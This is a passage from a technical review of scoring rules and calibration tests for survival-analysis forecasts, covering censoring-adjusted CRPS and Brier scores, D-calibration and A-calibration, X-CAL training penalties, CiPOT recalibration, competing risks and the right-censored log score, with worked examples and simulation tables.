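If a patient's death is observed, the score is the ordinary CRPS. If the patient drops out, it penalizes only the predicted probability of death before the dropout, because later outcomes are unknown. This gives deaths too much influence, although the rule seems fair for each patient individually.

A patient counts as alive at time s only if still under observation then, which has probability S₀(s) · G(s). A patient whose death is recorded counts as dead at every later time, including times when the study would have lost touch with most patients. The probability of counting as dead at s is therefore ∫₀ˢ f₀(u)G(u) du, which is more than the (1 − S₀(s)) · G(s) needed to keep deaths and survivors in their true proportions. As a result, the forecast that scores best overstates the probability of death.

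Zobolas and colleagues give an example in which both death and dropout have a constant hazard of 1 per year. The true distribution has an expected Survival-CRPS of 0.208, but a forecast with a hazard of 1.5 gets 0.195, which is better because lower scores are better. The constant hazard with the best expected score is about 1.4, which implies a mean survival time of less than nine months when the true mean is a year.

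Avati and colleagues argued that the score is proper because it resembles a weighted CRPS. According to Zobolas and colleagues, Avati's group gave no formal proof, and Rindt and colleagues later showed that the argument does not hold.

Jonkers and colleagues correct the score by multiplying (1 − F(s))² by G(s)/G(y), so that a death counts less at later times, as fewer patients remain under observation. In the example with constant hazards, the true distribution then scores 0.167, which is better than the 0.179 for the forecast with a hazard of 1.5.

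### Censoring the forecast as well as the patient

Jonkers and colleagues derive this factor from a general method published in June 2026. The method removes from the forecast the same information that censoring removed from the data, then compares the two, whereas the usual approach tries to reconstruct the missing outcomes.

Suppose a patient's follow-up must end at a known time c. The study will record either a death before c or the fact that the patient was still event-free at c. A forecast of the survival time implies a forecast for this record: it keeps the predicted probabilities of death before c and combines everything later into one probability of reaching c. Since the study always observes the record, an ordinary proper score can grade this reduced forecast. For the CRPS, the result is

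∫₀^y F(s)² ds + δ ∫_y^c (1 − F(s))² ds

In most studies the censoring time c is known only for patients who dropped out. For a patient who died at y, we know only that c is at least y. The method then averages the score over the distribution of C among patients with C ≥ y.

For example, suppose a predicted survival curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over four years, and a patient dies after one year. Half of all patients have a possible follow-up c of two years, and the other half have four. The score is 0.021 + 0.396 = 0.417 with c = 2 and 0.021 + 0.563 = 0.583 with c = 4. This patient's c is unknown, so the score is the average, 0.5. The factor G(s)/G(y) gives the same result in one step, because it is 1 until the end of year 2 and 0.5 until the end of year 4.

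This score is proper because, for each fixed censoring time c, it is an ordinary proper score for something the study fully observes. The true survival distribution therefore has an expected score at least as good as any other for each c. If dropout is independent of the time of death among patients with the same characteristics, the overall expected score is an average of these fixed-c expected scores over the true distribution of C. The true survival distribution still scores at least as well as any other after averaging, provided that the weights in the average do not depend on the forecast.

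At a single date, the method gives nothing new. Jonkers and colleagues show that their Brier score, divided by G(t), is exactly the weighted Brier score of Graf and colleagues. The difference appears when the analyst integrates over time. The excess score in their version is

∫ G(t) · (S(t) − S₀(t))² dt

whereas the IBS gives every date up to the horizon the same weight. Their score needs no horizon, because dates with few patients under observation automatically count for little. This avoids the exploding weights, but it also makes the ranking of wrong models depend on how the study lost its patients.

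Suppose G, the probability of remaining uncensored, falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 60 months. One model is off by 10 percentage points for the first 20 months, and another is off by 10 points for the last 25. The first model has the better IBS over 60 months because its error is shorter. The version by Jonkers and colleagues weights errors by G, so the early error counts as 16.7 full months and the late one as 5.2, and the second model scores better. Longer follow-up of the same patients could reverse that result.

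### Letting the forecast fill in the missing outcomes

Another approach estimates when each patient who dropped out would have died. Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four scoring rules to censored data by weighting the possible times of death, and proves that the extended rules are proper if the weights are correct. Correct weights require the true distribution of event times, which the forecast is supposed to predict. An analyst can take the weights from the forecast under evaluation, but then the estimates of the missing outcomes change with the forecast.

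Jonkers and colleagues tested the consequences on 1,000 simulated patients under each of four types of censoring. In the first three, they compared the true forecast with four wrong ones: one with survival times that were too long, one too spread out, one too narrow and one with too much probability at late times. The fourth was a stress test designed to exploit weights taken from the forecast. The table gives the rank of the true forecast among the five, where 1 is best.

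| Score | Same cut-off for all | Random dropout | Dropout depends on characteristics | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores of Jonkers and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yanagisawa's scores, true weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights from the forecast: quantile loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights from the forecast: log score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights from the forecast: Brier, over all time intervals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
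| Weights from the forecast: Brier, at single dates | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Weights from the forecast: ranked probability score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

(The ranked probability score is a version of the CRPS for time intervals.)

In the stress test, half of the patients die shortly after time 10 and half shortly after time 20. Independently, 60% drop out just before the earlier deaths begin. The wrong forecasts put at least 95% of the probability on the late deaths. If such a forecast supplies the weights, nearly all of the dropouts count as late deaths, and only about 20% of the deaths in the completed data are early. The forecast itself then supplies 60% of the outcomes used to grade it. The best of these forecasts had a ranked probability score of 4.60, compared with 6.25 for the true distribution (lower is better). On the CRPS of Jonkers and colleagues, the true distribution scored better, with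 1.02 compared with 1.70.

The stress test shows that the flaw can be severe, but few real models would produce forecasts like those. The ranked probability score also favored a wrong forecast with more ordinary errors. When all patients had the same cut-off, that forecast scored 1.47 and the true distribution scored 1.68 (lower is better). Some other results in the table are less certain because the scores are so close and each setting had only one sample of patients. In the same setting, for example, the CRPS of Jonkers and colleagues was 0.1129 for the true distribution and 0.1133 for the best wrong forecast. The support for these scores therefore comes mainly from the proof.

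They also need a good estimate of G. Jonkers and colleagues recommend fitting it on separate data, or on other parts of the test data, and using the same estimate for every forecast. They repeated the experiment with estimates of G that ignored patients' characteristics. When dropout did depend on those characteristics, the true distribution still scored best with a Kaplan–Meier estimate. With a Weibull estimate, one version of the Brier score rated the forecast with too much late probability slightly better than the true distribution (0.1273 versus 0.1279).

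### Nothing after the last follow-up

Jonkers and colleagues show that, for a patient with given characteristics, their scores identify the true distribution at every time t for which the chance of remaining uncensored beyond t is above zero. No score based on the same data can identify it at later times. If follow-up lasts two years, a five-year survival probability is an extrapolation, and so is a mean survival time if some patients survive beyond that.

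The limit can differ between patients. In the study with early and late enrolment, the predicted curve can be checked against the data for four years in one group and two in the other, even though a model's curves for both groups cover the same length of time.

In another simulation by Jonkers and colleagues, censoring hid most of the difference in score between two neural networks. Each patient had two event times, and follow-up ended for everyone at time 3. They trained one network with a score that allowed for censoring and the other as if every patient who reached the cut-off had the event at that moment. On the censored data, the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several event times, was 0.640 for the first network and 0.644 for the second, a gap of less than 1%. Because the data were simulated, they could also score both networks on the complete event times, where the scores were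 1.324 and 1.394, a gap of 5%.

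## Do tests of distributional calibration supply what the score leaves out?

Haider and colleagues proposed D-calibration, a test that counts deaths in each band of predicted survival probability. It distinguishes some forecasts that have the same IBS. But a model can pass the test even when its predictions are wrong for every patient, and heavy censoring makes the test easier to pass.

### How D-calibration works

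A patient whose curve has a median of 18 months may want to know whether to believe it. One death cannot settle that, so the test pools many patients, each with their own curve. For each patient who died, the analyst reads off the predicted survival probability at the actual time of death. Haider and colleagues give these four cancer patients as an example:

| Patient | Predicted median (months) | Death (months) | Predicted survival at death |
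|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 43.4 | 84.7% |
| 2 | 39.6 | 31.1 | 59.8% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 30.4% |
| 4 | 13.9 | 48.3 | 12.8% |

One death falls in each quarter of the scale, as it should on average. The full test uses ten bins of 10 percentage points. If Oₖ of the n deaths fall in bin k, Pearson's chi-squared statistic is

χ² = Σₖ (Oₖ − n/10)² / (n/10)

For true forecasts, the test statistic averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 in about 5% of samples. A model passes if its statistic is below 16.9 (p > 0.05).

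The bins should be even because of the probability integral transform. Let S be a patient's true survival curve, T the time of death and p any number between 0 and 1, and let tₚ be the time at which the curve reaches p. The curve falls over time, so S(T) is at most p exactly when the patient dies at tₚ or later. Therefore

P(S(T) ≤ p) = P(T ≥ tₚ) = S(tₚ) = p

Each bin of width 0.1 thus has a probability of 10% for every patient, whatever the shape of the curve, so the analyst can pool patients with very different prognoses. The curve has to be continuous, but *A-calibration* (Simonsen and Waagepetersen, 2025) points out that flat stretches cause no problem when all deaths are observed.

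A patient who drops out has no recorded time of death, so the predicted survival probability at death is unknown. Suppose the probability at dropout is 0.25. The value at death must be lower, and if the curve is right, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.25. The bin from 0.2 to 0.3 covers 0.05 of that range, and each of the two bins below it covers 0.1. Haider and colleagues split the patient's count in the same proportions, adding 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 to the top bin and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 to each of the other two. A patient who drops out at time zero adds 0.1 to every bin, and one who drops out when the curve is already below 0.1 adds 1 to the lowest bin.

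### Forecasts that tie on the IBS

Forecasts A and B had the same expected IBS of 0.200, although A puts the event too late and B concentrates it too much in the middle of the period. Their bins look different:

| Predicted survival at the event | Forecast A | Forecast B | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 31.6% | 35.3% | 10% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 13.1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 0.1 to 0.8, average per bin | 7.2% | 3.7% | 10% |
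| 0 to 0.1 | 5.1% | 35.3% | 10% |
| Average χ² with 100 events | 66 | 167 | 9 |

The figure for A is 31.6% because its predicted survival probability at time u, 1 − u², stays above 0.9 until u = √0.1 ≈ 0.316, when 31.6% of the events have happened. For B, the 31.6% of events that happen before its predicted range begins all have a predicted survival probability of 1, and another 3.7% fall in the same bin because they happen while the curve drops from 1 to 0.9.

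Both forecasts clearly fail the test, and the bins show how each is wrong. An excess of events in the high bins means that patients die earlier than predicted, and an excess in both outer bins means that the predicted distributions are too narrow. The mirror image of A, which predicts deaths too early, has 31.6% of events in the lowest bin instead of the highest. It has the same IBS and χ² as A, so only the bins show the direction of the error.

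Model C, which gives everyone the average curve, and Model D, which exaggerates the difference between two groups, also had equal scores. If patients still alive at the end are counted as censored, Model C has 10% of patients in every bin, while Model D has 14% in each of the top two bins, 17.8% in the lowest and 7.8% in each of the others. The test therefore separates the two models, but Model C does better despite containing no individual information.

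### Brief and late errors

D-calibration measures an error by the share of deaths it affects, regardless of how many months it lasts. Suppose 30% of patients die on the day of an operation, but a model predicts that those deaths will all come at the end of the first month. Over a 60-month horizon, this error adds only 0.3²/60 = 0.0015 to the IBS. But in the D-calibration test, 30% of deaths fall in the top bin and none in the next two, so χ² averages 68 with 100 deaths.

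If the share is 5%, as in the earlier example, the test doesn't detect the error. The deaths on the first day fall in the top bin, together with the 5% that happen while the curve drops from 0.95 to 0.9, so the bin contains exactly the 10% it should. The test likewise misses any other error that leaves patients in the right bin. It also can't detect the error in the model that gave five-year survivors a 90% chance of living another year instead of 50%, because all deaths after year 5 belong in the lowest bin whatever the model predicts. Narrower bins would separate these cases, but with 100 bins and 1,000 deaths, only ten deaths would be expected in each.

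### Fixed-time calibration is a different test

Fixed-time calibration concerns one date. The usual version, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, sorts patients by their predicted probability of dying by that date and divides them into ten groups of equal size. With nⱼ patients, an average predicted probability p̄ⱼ and Oⱼ deaths in group j, the statistic is

Σⱼ (Oⱼ − nⱼp̄ⱼ)² / [nⱼp̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ)]

When some patients drop out, Oⱼ comes from the group's own Kaplan–Meier estimate. Haider and colleagues cannot apply the test to a Kaplan–Meier curve for the whole population, because that curve gives every patient the same probability and they cannot sort patients by it.

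Two small examples in their paper show that passing one test does not imply passing the other. In both, four patients have a predicted 75% chance of being alive at the chosen date and four others have a predicted 25% chance.

| | Calibrated at the date only | D-calibrated only |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at the date, of the four given 75% | 3 | 2 |
| Alive at the date, of the four given 25% | 1 | 2 |
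| Deaths while the patient's own curve is above 50% | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

In the left column, the shares of patients alive match the predictions, but seven of the eight patients outlive their predicted medians. In the right column, half the patients die before their predicted medians, which is the correct share, but only because opposite errors in the two prognosis groups cancel. All four patients with the good prognosis die before their medians, and all four with the bad prognosis outlive theirs.

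A clinic that bases treatment decisions on five-year risks needs a calibration test at five years, and evenly filled bins can't replace it. An analyst who cares about the whole curve would have to repeat the fixed-time test at many time points, and Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021) note in *X-CAL* that there is no clear way to combine the results.

### What forecasters mean by calibration

Statisticians who evaluate other kinds of forecast have several definitions of calibration, and D-calibration is one of the weaker ones. In terms of survival curves:

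- Marginal calibration means that the average of all predicted curves equals the survival curve of the population.
- Probabilistic calibration means that the predicted probabilities at the actual outcomes are evenly spread, which is what D-calibration tests.
- Threshold calibration means that at every date, among patients with the same predicted survival probability, that share survives. It is fixed-time calibration at all dates.
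- Auto-calibration means that among patients with the same entire curve, the times of death follow that curve.

According to Arnold and colleagues, auto-calibration implies threshold calibration, which under some regularity conditions implies probabilistic calibration. A model that is calibrated at every date is therefore normally D-calibrated, and the result in the left column of the table above is possible only because that model is right at a single date. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that marginal and probabilistic calibration do not imply each other.

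Two of the forecasters from Gneiting and Ranjan show why. One knows the signal but adds random errors. These cancel in the bins but make the average forecast too spread out, with a variance of 2.5 compared with 2 for the outcomes. The other reverses the sign of the signal. Its average forecast is right because high and low signals are equally common, but nearly every individual forecast is wrong.

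| | Marginal | Probabilistic (D-calibration) | Threshold | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, the average curve for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model D, exaggerated differences | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random error added | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sign reversed | Yes | No | No | No |

*Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) treats the even spread as a consequence of auto-calibration rather than a kind of calibration in its own right. The example of the forecaster with the random error supports that view. An even spread is weak evidence that the curves are right, although an uneven one proves that something is wrong with them.

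Auto-calibration would be the better standard. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes it as the universal standard for yes-or-no outcomes, where the forecast is a single probability. It is difficult to check for whole survival curves because two patients rarely have the same predicted curve. Even auto-calibration does not require a model to use any information about individual patients, since Model C uses none and passes all four tests.

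The same is true of any Kaplan–Meier curve estimated from enough patients. The time of death of a patient drawn at random from a population follows the population's curve, so the proof of even bins applies to that curve too. Haider and colleagues prove this and call the Kaplan–Meier curve the least informative model, since it treats all patients alike. Reports of D-calibration therefore need to include a measure of individual accuracy.

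### The p-value depends on the number of patients

Haider and colleagues advise that a patient should believe a curve whenever the p-value exceeds 0.05. This rule is too lenient, because a test with few patients can miss large errors. With 50 patients, Model D has an average χ² of about 13 and would usually pass, even though its predictions for the end of the period are wrong by 20 percentage points for everyone. With 500 patients, the average χ² is 70.

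Large samples have the opposite problem. If a model's bins alternate between 11% and 9% of deaths, an error few patients would care about, its χ² averages 10 with 100 deaths and 109 with 10,000. No real model is exactly true, so any of them will fail on a large enough test set. Simonsen and Waagepetersen suggest a stricter cut-off, such as 1%, for anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer.

They also consider using the p-value as a graded measure, with a higher value meaning better calibration. This works only if the test data have the same size and distribution for every model and the bins are the same, so an analyst cannot compare p-values from different studies.

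Even on the same data, the highest p-value does not identify the best model. With complete data, the p-value of the true forecast is random and averages about 0.5. A Kaplan–Meier curve fitted to the test patients themselves has almost perfectly even bins and a p-value near 1. In Haider and colleagues' experiments, the Kaplan–Meier p-value reached 1.000 on all eight datasets, probably in part because they divided the patients so that each part had nearly the same distribution of times. Lillelund and colleagues stress that neither D-calibration nor the fixed-time test is a proper scoring rule, since both return a p-value rather than a loss that a model can minimise.

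### Censoring makes the bins look even

One advantage of D-calibration over the weighted IBS is that it needs no estimate of G, the probability of remaining uncensored. Simonsen and Waagepetersen prove that if the predicted curves are true, the bins stay even in expectation when dropout depends on patients' characteristics, provided it is unrelated to the time of death among patients with the same characteristics. With such dropout, a single Kaplan–Meier estimate of G can make the IBS favour a wrong forecast.

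The test's weakness is that it fills in missing deaths by assuming that the model is right. Suppose 50 patients die and forecast A gets an average χ² of 37. Then add 100 patients who dropped out at time zero. Each adds 0.1 to both the observed and expected counts in every bin. The differences between observed and expected counts stay the same, but the expected counts in the denominators triple, so χ² falls to 12 and the forecast usually passes. Those 100 patients supply no information about the forecast, and A would fail the test if they were deleted.

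Haider and colleagues warned about dropouts at time zero. Ordinary dropout has a similar but milder effect. Goldstein and colleagues write that a miscalibrated model will look more even than it would if all deaths were observed, whatever the pattern of censoring.

This matters especially for cancer research. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, reports censoring rates of 40% to 85% in the patient groups of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a widely used collection of tumour data. In the benchmark of Dening and colleagues, the test rejected DeepHit in 33.8% of cases on datasets with at most 40% censoring, but in only 13.3% on those with at least 80%. The datasets differ in other ways too, so censoring may not explain the whole drop, but the method of filling in deaths would lower the rejection rate as censoring rises.

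### A-calibration

Simonsen and Waagepetersen keep the bins but treat dropouts differently. Their test, A-calibration, counts only observed deaths and adjusts the expected number. It adapts a general test for censored data that the statistician Michael Akritas published in 1988.

Suppose 400 patients are still under observation when their own predicted curves pass 0.5. If the curves are right and nobody drops out, a fifth of them should die before their curves reach 0.4, because (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. The expected count in that bin is therefore 80. If people drop out within the bin, the calculation uses the smaller number still under observation at each point:

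Eₖ = n ∫ (1 − Ĥ(v)) / (1 − v) dv

Here v is the predicted probability of having died, n is the number of patients, and the integral covers bin k. Ĥ(v) is the share of patients whose follow-up ended, through death or dropout, before their predicted probability of death exceeded v. The statistic has the same form as before, Σₖ (Nₖ − Eₖ)²/Eₖ, where Nₖ is the number of observed deaths in the bin. A patient who drops out at time zero adds nothing to Nₖ or Eₖ, so the 100 early dropouts in the example above would not change the result for forecast A.

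To compare the tests, Simonsen and Waagepetersen simulated survival times from a known model with four patient characteristics, in test sets of 100 or 1,000 patients. They tried three patterns of censoring and repeated each setting 20,000 times. With 1,000 patients and 20% of them censored at a constant rate, D-calibration rejected the true model 1.7% of the time (a caption in the paper gives 1.3%) instead of the intended 5%. A-calibration rejected it close to 5% of the time.

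A test that rejects fewer true models will also miss more false ones. A-calibration detected wrongly shaped survival curves more often than D-calibration, even after Simonsen and Waagepetersen tightened its cut-off to match D-calibration's lower rate of false alarms. With a shape parameter 20% too low and 1,000 patients, A-calibration rejected the model nearly every time, even when half the patients were censored. D-calibration did slightly better in a few settings with little or no censoring. A-calibration therefore has an advantage mainly in datasets with many dropouts, which are the usual kind.

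They also tested three models on 2,982 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, 57% of them censored. The crudest model, which used only the patient's age, was badly calibrated at five years, with a calibration slope of 0.59 instead of the ideal 1. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, its average p-value was 0.019 under A-calibration and 0.341 under D-calibration. Averaging p-values is questionable, and Haider and colleagues avoid it by pooling the predictions into one test. But the difference between the two averages is large and consistent with the simulations.

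A-calibration has the other weaknesses of D-calibration. The number of bins is still arbitrary, the result is still a p-value, and a model that predicts the population's average curve for everyone still passes. If follow-up has a fixed end, the lowest bins may contain no data. Simonsen and Waagepetersen then stop at the last observed value, but they admit that this workaround has no theoretical justification.

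### Calibration as a training penalty

Goldstein and colleagues drop the p-value and use the size of the error instead. They subtract each bin's width from its observed share of deaths, square the differences, and add them up. With ten bins, the error is 0.057 for forecast A and 0.160 for forecast B, regardless of the number of patients, apart from random variation. Even a true forecast has an average error of 0.9/n, where n is the number of observed deaths, or 0.009 with 100 deaths.

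Their method, X-CAL, adds this error to the quantity that a model minimises during training:

loss = −log-likelihood + λ × calibration error

The weight λ determines how much calibration counts. A death is either in a bin or not, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. X-CAL therefore replaces the bins' sharp edges with very steep slopes. It also minimises an upper bound on the calibration error, because the bound is easier to estimate from small batches of data.

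The results for two models show the effect of increasing λ. One is a neural network that predicts artificial survival times from images of handwritten digits, with about half the times censored. The other is a simple parametric (Weibull) model of brain cancer survival, tested on 277 patients.

| λ | Digits: calibration error | Digits: C-index | Brain cancer: calibration error | Brain cancer: C-index |
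|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.392 | 0.902 | 0.035 | 0.788 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.873 | 0.028 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.794 | 0.009 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.696 | 0.003 | 0.702 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.573 | 0.007 | 0.575 |

With a light penalty (λ = 10), the brain cancer model loses almost no discrimination and its calibration error falls by three quarters. The abstract's statement that X-CAL improves calibration without a large decrease in the C-index is fair for such settings. With λ = 1,000, however, both models rank patients little better than chance, and their calibration is no better than with λ = 100. An error of 0.003 is already about what a true forecast would have by chance with 277 observed deaths.

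This decline is to be expected, because the population's average curve can satisfy the penalty. With unlimited data, the penalty and the likelihood would not conflict. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the true individual curves have no calibration error and the best expected log-likelihood, so they would be the best solution for any λ. But real models have limited data and cannot represent every curve, so making everyone's predictions more alike is an easy way to reduce the penalty.

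### Errors that cancel between groups

Model C passes D-calibration, but its predictions are wrong for both groups of patients. It predicts that 60% of each group will die by the end of the period, when the true figures are 40% and 80%. Each of the top six bins contains 6.7% of the first group and 13.3% of the second, which average exactly 10%. Running the test separately in each group would reveal the error.

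Conditional calibration requires even bins among patients with the same characteristics. Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction*, give the example of a doctor who is deciding on heart surgery for an overweight man and needs a model calibrated for overweight men, not just for patients in general. With enough recorded characteristics, every patient is unique and has only one time of death, so no method can guarantee conditional calibration from a finite sample without further assumptions.

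One practical substitute is to name the important groups in advance. Suttaket and Kok (2025), in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization*, present GRADUATE, a neural network trained to rank patients well under constraints. The average predicted curve must match the Kaplan–Meier curve at every time step, both for the whole population and for each named group, and groups may overlap. Suttaket and Kok report that GRADUATE was better calibrated than four other methods on three medical datasets, both overall and within groups.

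The constraint requires marginal calibration within each group, which differs from requiring even bins. Model D meets it for the whole population because its two curves average to the right one, and violates it only if someone has specified the two groups. GRADUATE therefore guards against miscalibration in the specified groups, but errors can still cancel among the patients within each group.

Qi and colleagues instead search a quarter of the test patients for the worst group, which is the band of similar patients, defined by a weighted sum of their characteristics, in which the bins are most uneven. The band must contain a minimum share of the patients, since very small groups look uneven by chance. They then measure the calibration error in the same band among the other three quarters, so that the search doesn't inflate the result. In datasets with fewer than 1,000 patients, the band sometimes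 contained none of those remaining patients, so they report this measure only for the ten larger datasets.

They also propose a correction, CiPOT, for models that are already trained. It collects the predicted survival probabilities at death for held-out patients, then rescales the probabilities so that those values are evenly spread. In one of their illustrations, a third of the values are below 0.28 and two thirds are below 0.47. The correction changes a probability of 0.28 to 0.33 on every patient's curve, and 0.47 to 0.67. It never changes the order of patients at a given date, because it rescales all the curves in the same way.

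Qi and colleagues applied it to seven types of model on 15 datasets:

| Measure | Better | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, all patients | 95 | 9 | 0 |
| Calibration, worst band | 64 | 5 | 0 |
| IBS | 63 | 23 | 18 |
| C-index | 7 | 22 | 75 |

Fifty of the improvements were statistically significant for all patients, 29 for the worst band and 14 for the IBS. None of the losses in C-index was statistically significant. Better calibration therefore reduced discrimination only slightly here, and it usually improved the IBS.

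A single stretching can repair only errors that patients share, such as curves that are all too steep. It would leave Model C unchanged, since Model C's bins are already even. The theorem on conditional calibration reflects this limit, because it assumes that the original model approaches the true individual curves as the data grow, which leaves less and less to correct. Qi and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail in practice and rely on the experiments. For censored patients, CiPOT spreads the missing values evenly below the last known one, as D-calibration does, so heavy censoring should weaken the correction too.

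### More than one possible event

A patient with breast cancer may die of the cancer or of a heart attack, and death from one rules out death from the other. Statisticians call these competing risks. For each cause k, a model predicts the probability Fₖ(t) that the patient has died of it by time t.

D-calibration does not carry over directly to competing risks. If a patient's predicted chance of ever dying of breast cancer is 30%, then Fₖ(t), the predicted probability of dying of that cause by time t, never rises above 0.3, so its values at death cannot be evenly spread between 0 and 1. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides Fₖ at the time of death, T, by its final value. Among patients who die of cause k, the ratio Fₖ(T)/Fₖ(∞) should be evenly spread between 0 and 1.

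A censored patient counts partly towards each cause of death. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of eventually dying of each of two causes, and the patient drops out when the predicted probabilities of having died of them are 0.2 and 0.3. The predicted chance of still being alive is then 0.5, so the patient counts as (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6 of a death from the first cause and 0.4 of a death from the second. For each cause, the final measure compares the cumulative shares with an even spread, and it adds up the differences.

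Alberge and colleagues call the measure proper because the true probabilities minimise it, but the Aalen–Johansen curve, the counterpart of Kaplan–Meier for several causes, also reaches the minimum in large samples. The measure is therefore no better than ordinary D-calibration at detecting when a forecast lacks individual information.

They offer a second measure, the gap between the average predicted probability of each cause and the Aalen–Johansen curve, which is a form of marginal calibration. The table gives the share of five runs in which models trained on 10,000 records from SEER, an American cancer registry, passed each test:

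| Model | Even spread | Average matches |
|---|---|---|
| Aalen–Johansen | 100% | 100% |
| SurvivalBoost | 100% | 0% |
| Random survival forest | 80% | 40% |
| Fine–Gray | 20% | 100% |
| DeepHit | 0% | 0% |
| SurvTRACE | 0% | 0% |

SurvivalBoost (a model built from decision trees) and Fine–Gray (a regression model similar to Cox's) get nearly opposite results. These results seem to conflict with a theorem in the same paper, which states that the two kinds of calibration are equivalent if the predicted curves rise continuously. With a single cause, the theorem would mean that marginal calibration and D-calibration always coincide. But the two forecasters of Gneiting and Ranjan, if their forecasts are read as predictions of the logarithm of survival time, show that a model can pass either test and fail the other. An analyst therefore has reason to run both.

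The even-spread measure also needs Fₖ(∞), the probability of ever dying of each cause. A study with a few years of follow-up cannot provide this probability, so Alberge and colleagues have to assume that the curves have nearly levelled off by the last predicted date. Their measure based on averages does not need this assumption, because it compares the curves only up to that date.

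## Would another scoring rule judge the whole distribution better?

Forecasts A and B have the same expected IBS, even though B gives no probability to the times at which 63% of the events happen. The log score distinguishes them because it evaluates each forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. Other rules keep the squared error but change how much each date or quantile counts. Each alternative more heavily penalizes some error that barely affects the IBS, but each also has drawbacks.

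### The right-censored log score

For a patient with recorded time y, where δ is 1 for a death and 0 for a dropout, the score is

−[ δ · log f(y) + (1 − δ) · log S(y) ]

The logarithm is natural, and lower scores are better. Suppose a predicted survival curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over four years, so its density is 0.25 per year. For a patient who dies after three years, the score is −log 0.25 = 1.39. For a patient who drops out after one year, when the predicted survival probability is 0.75, the score is −log 0.75 = 0.29.

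Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this score is proper if dropout is independent of the time of death among patients with the same characteristics. They first fix the time c at which a patient's follow-up must end. With f₀ and S₀ for the true density and survival curve, the excess score is then

∫₀ᶜ f₀ log(f₀/f) dt + S₀(c) · log[ S₀(c)/S(c) ]

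They rewrite this as a penalty for the wrong probability of dying before c plus a penalty for the wrong timing of those deaths. Neither penalty can be negative, and both are zero for the true distribution. This holds for every c, so it also holds on average when c varies at random.

The proof needs no estimate of G, the probability of remaining uncensored. A squared-error score also evaluates the forecast at dates after the death, so the analyst has to know how long the study would have kept observing that patient. The log score uses the forecast only up to the recorded time, so a death at y gets the same score whatever the censoring time c.

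For example, if death and dropout both have a constant hazard of 1 per year, a forecast with hazard b has an expected log score of ½(b − log b). This is lowest at the true hazard, b = 1, where it equals 0.500. It rises to 0.547 at b = 1.5, the wrong forecast that scored better than the true one under the Survival-CRPS.

The difference matters most when some kinds of patients drop out more than others. In one simulation by Rindt and colleagues, everyone has a mean survival time of 10, but one group drops out after a time of 1 on average and the other never does. A false forecast gives the first group a mean of 4. With a single Kaplan–Meier estimate of G, this forecast gets a better IBS than the true distribution (0.031 compared with 0.032) but a worse log score (1.820 compared with 1.795). The log score also fails if patients drop out because they are about to die.

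### Errors that become expensive

When the event is equally likely at every moment between 0 and 1, forecast A has density 2u. Its excess log score is the average of −log(2u), which is 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31. B's excess log score is infinite because events happen where its density is zero.

The score can also be written in terms of the predicted hazard h:

∫₀^y h(s) ds − δ · log h(y)

It therefore checks the risk at each moment among people who have reached that moment, which is where the IBS is weakest. The table compares the two kinds of score on errors from earlier sections. For the constant hazards, the squared-error column gives the CRPS in years.

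| Error | Excess squared-error score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0.033 | 0.31 |
| Forecast B | 0.033 | infinite |
| Mean survival of two years predicted, true mean one year | 0.167 | 0.19 |
| Mean survival of four months predicted, true mean one year | 0.167 | 0.90 |
| 5% die on the day of an operation, but the model gives that day 0.1% and the last day of the month 4.9% | 0.00004 | 0.20 |

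The last row uses the predicted probability of death on each day instead of a density. The 5% of patients who die on the first day each score log 50 ≈ 3.9 worse than under the true forecast, and this penalty is no smaller because the survival curve is wrong for only a month.

Late errors also add more to the log score than to the Brier score. Suppose again that 2% of patients survive for five years, and that a model gives them a 90% chance of living another year when the true chance is 50%. On average, this error adds 0.51 to the log score per five-year survivor, or 0.02 × 0.51 = 0.010 per original patient, compared with 0.000064 for the Brier score at year 6.

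### Zero density and jagged curves

A single death at a time of zero predicted density gives the model an infinite score, however good its other predictions are. Analysts can avoid this by mixing a little of a broad distribution into the prediction, but the result then depends on how much they add. If B spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the whole period, its excess falls from infinity to 2.5, and if it spreads only 0.1%, the excess is 4.0. Either change barely affects the IBS.

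A more basic problem is that many survival models predict curves made of steps, which have no density until somebody smooths them. These include random survival forests, Cox models with the usual baseline estimate and Kaplan–Meier curves. To get a density, Rindt and colleagues took the slope of the curve across several neighbouring steps. These are their log scores on a breast cancer dataset with 2,232 patients, with the signs reversed so that lower is better. SuMo-net is their own neural network, built to have an exact density. Cox-Time is a neural version of the Cox model in which effects can change over time.

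| Slope taken across | Cox | Cox-Time | DeepHit | SuMo-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.603 | 0.569 | 0.805 | 0.391 |
| 3 steps | 0.498 | 0.454 | 0.719 | 0.391 |
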